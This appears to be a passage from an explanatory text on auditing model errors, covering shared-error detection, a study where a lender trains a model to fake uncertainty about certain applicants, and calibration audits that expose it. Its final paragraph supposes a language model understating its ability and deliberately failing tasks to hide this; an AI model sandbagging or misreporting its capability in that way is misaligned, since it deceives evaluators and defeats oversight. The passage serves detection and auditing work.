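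Even without an answer key, testers can detect some of the errors that models share. If two models both accept a statement and its negation, they must share at least one error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts these shared contradictions to get a minimum number of shared errors. The count misses cases where both models accept a false statement and reject its negation, so a count of zero does not rule out shared errors.

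### When uncertainty is faked

A company can also use abstention as an excuse. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them can train its model to be unsure about them, then send every "uncertain" case through a review so tedious that many give up. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) show in *Confidential Guardian* that this is feasible. In one experiment, they targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan. Training pushed the model's confidence for this group towards 60% while keeping the correct answer the most likely one. Accuracy for the group stayed at about 94%, so an audit of accuracy would have missed the manipulation.

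A calibration audit can detect this underconfidence, because a model that is right 94% of the time should not be only 60% confident. The auditor has to check each confidence bin separately. The targeted group made up only 2% of the cases, so the overall expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the error in the targeted bin was 0.11. The researchers also designed a cryptographic proof that the confidence values come from the model the lender has committed to, without revealing the model. This took 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model, but an estimated five and a half minutes per image for a larger network that estimates age from photographs. The audit works poorly if the auditor's data contain few people from the targeted group. A large calibration error can also have an innocent cause, so it is a reason to investigate but does not prove intent.

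A language model might also misstate its own ability, for example by reporting low confidence on tasks it can do. Comparing its estimates with its results would reveal this, unless it also failed those tasks on purpose, which would make the low estimates look accurate.
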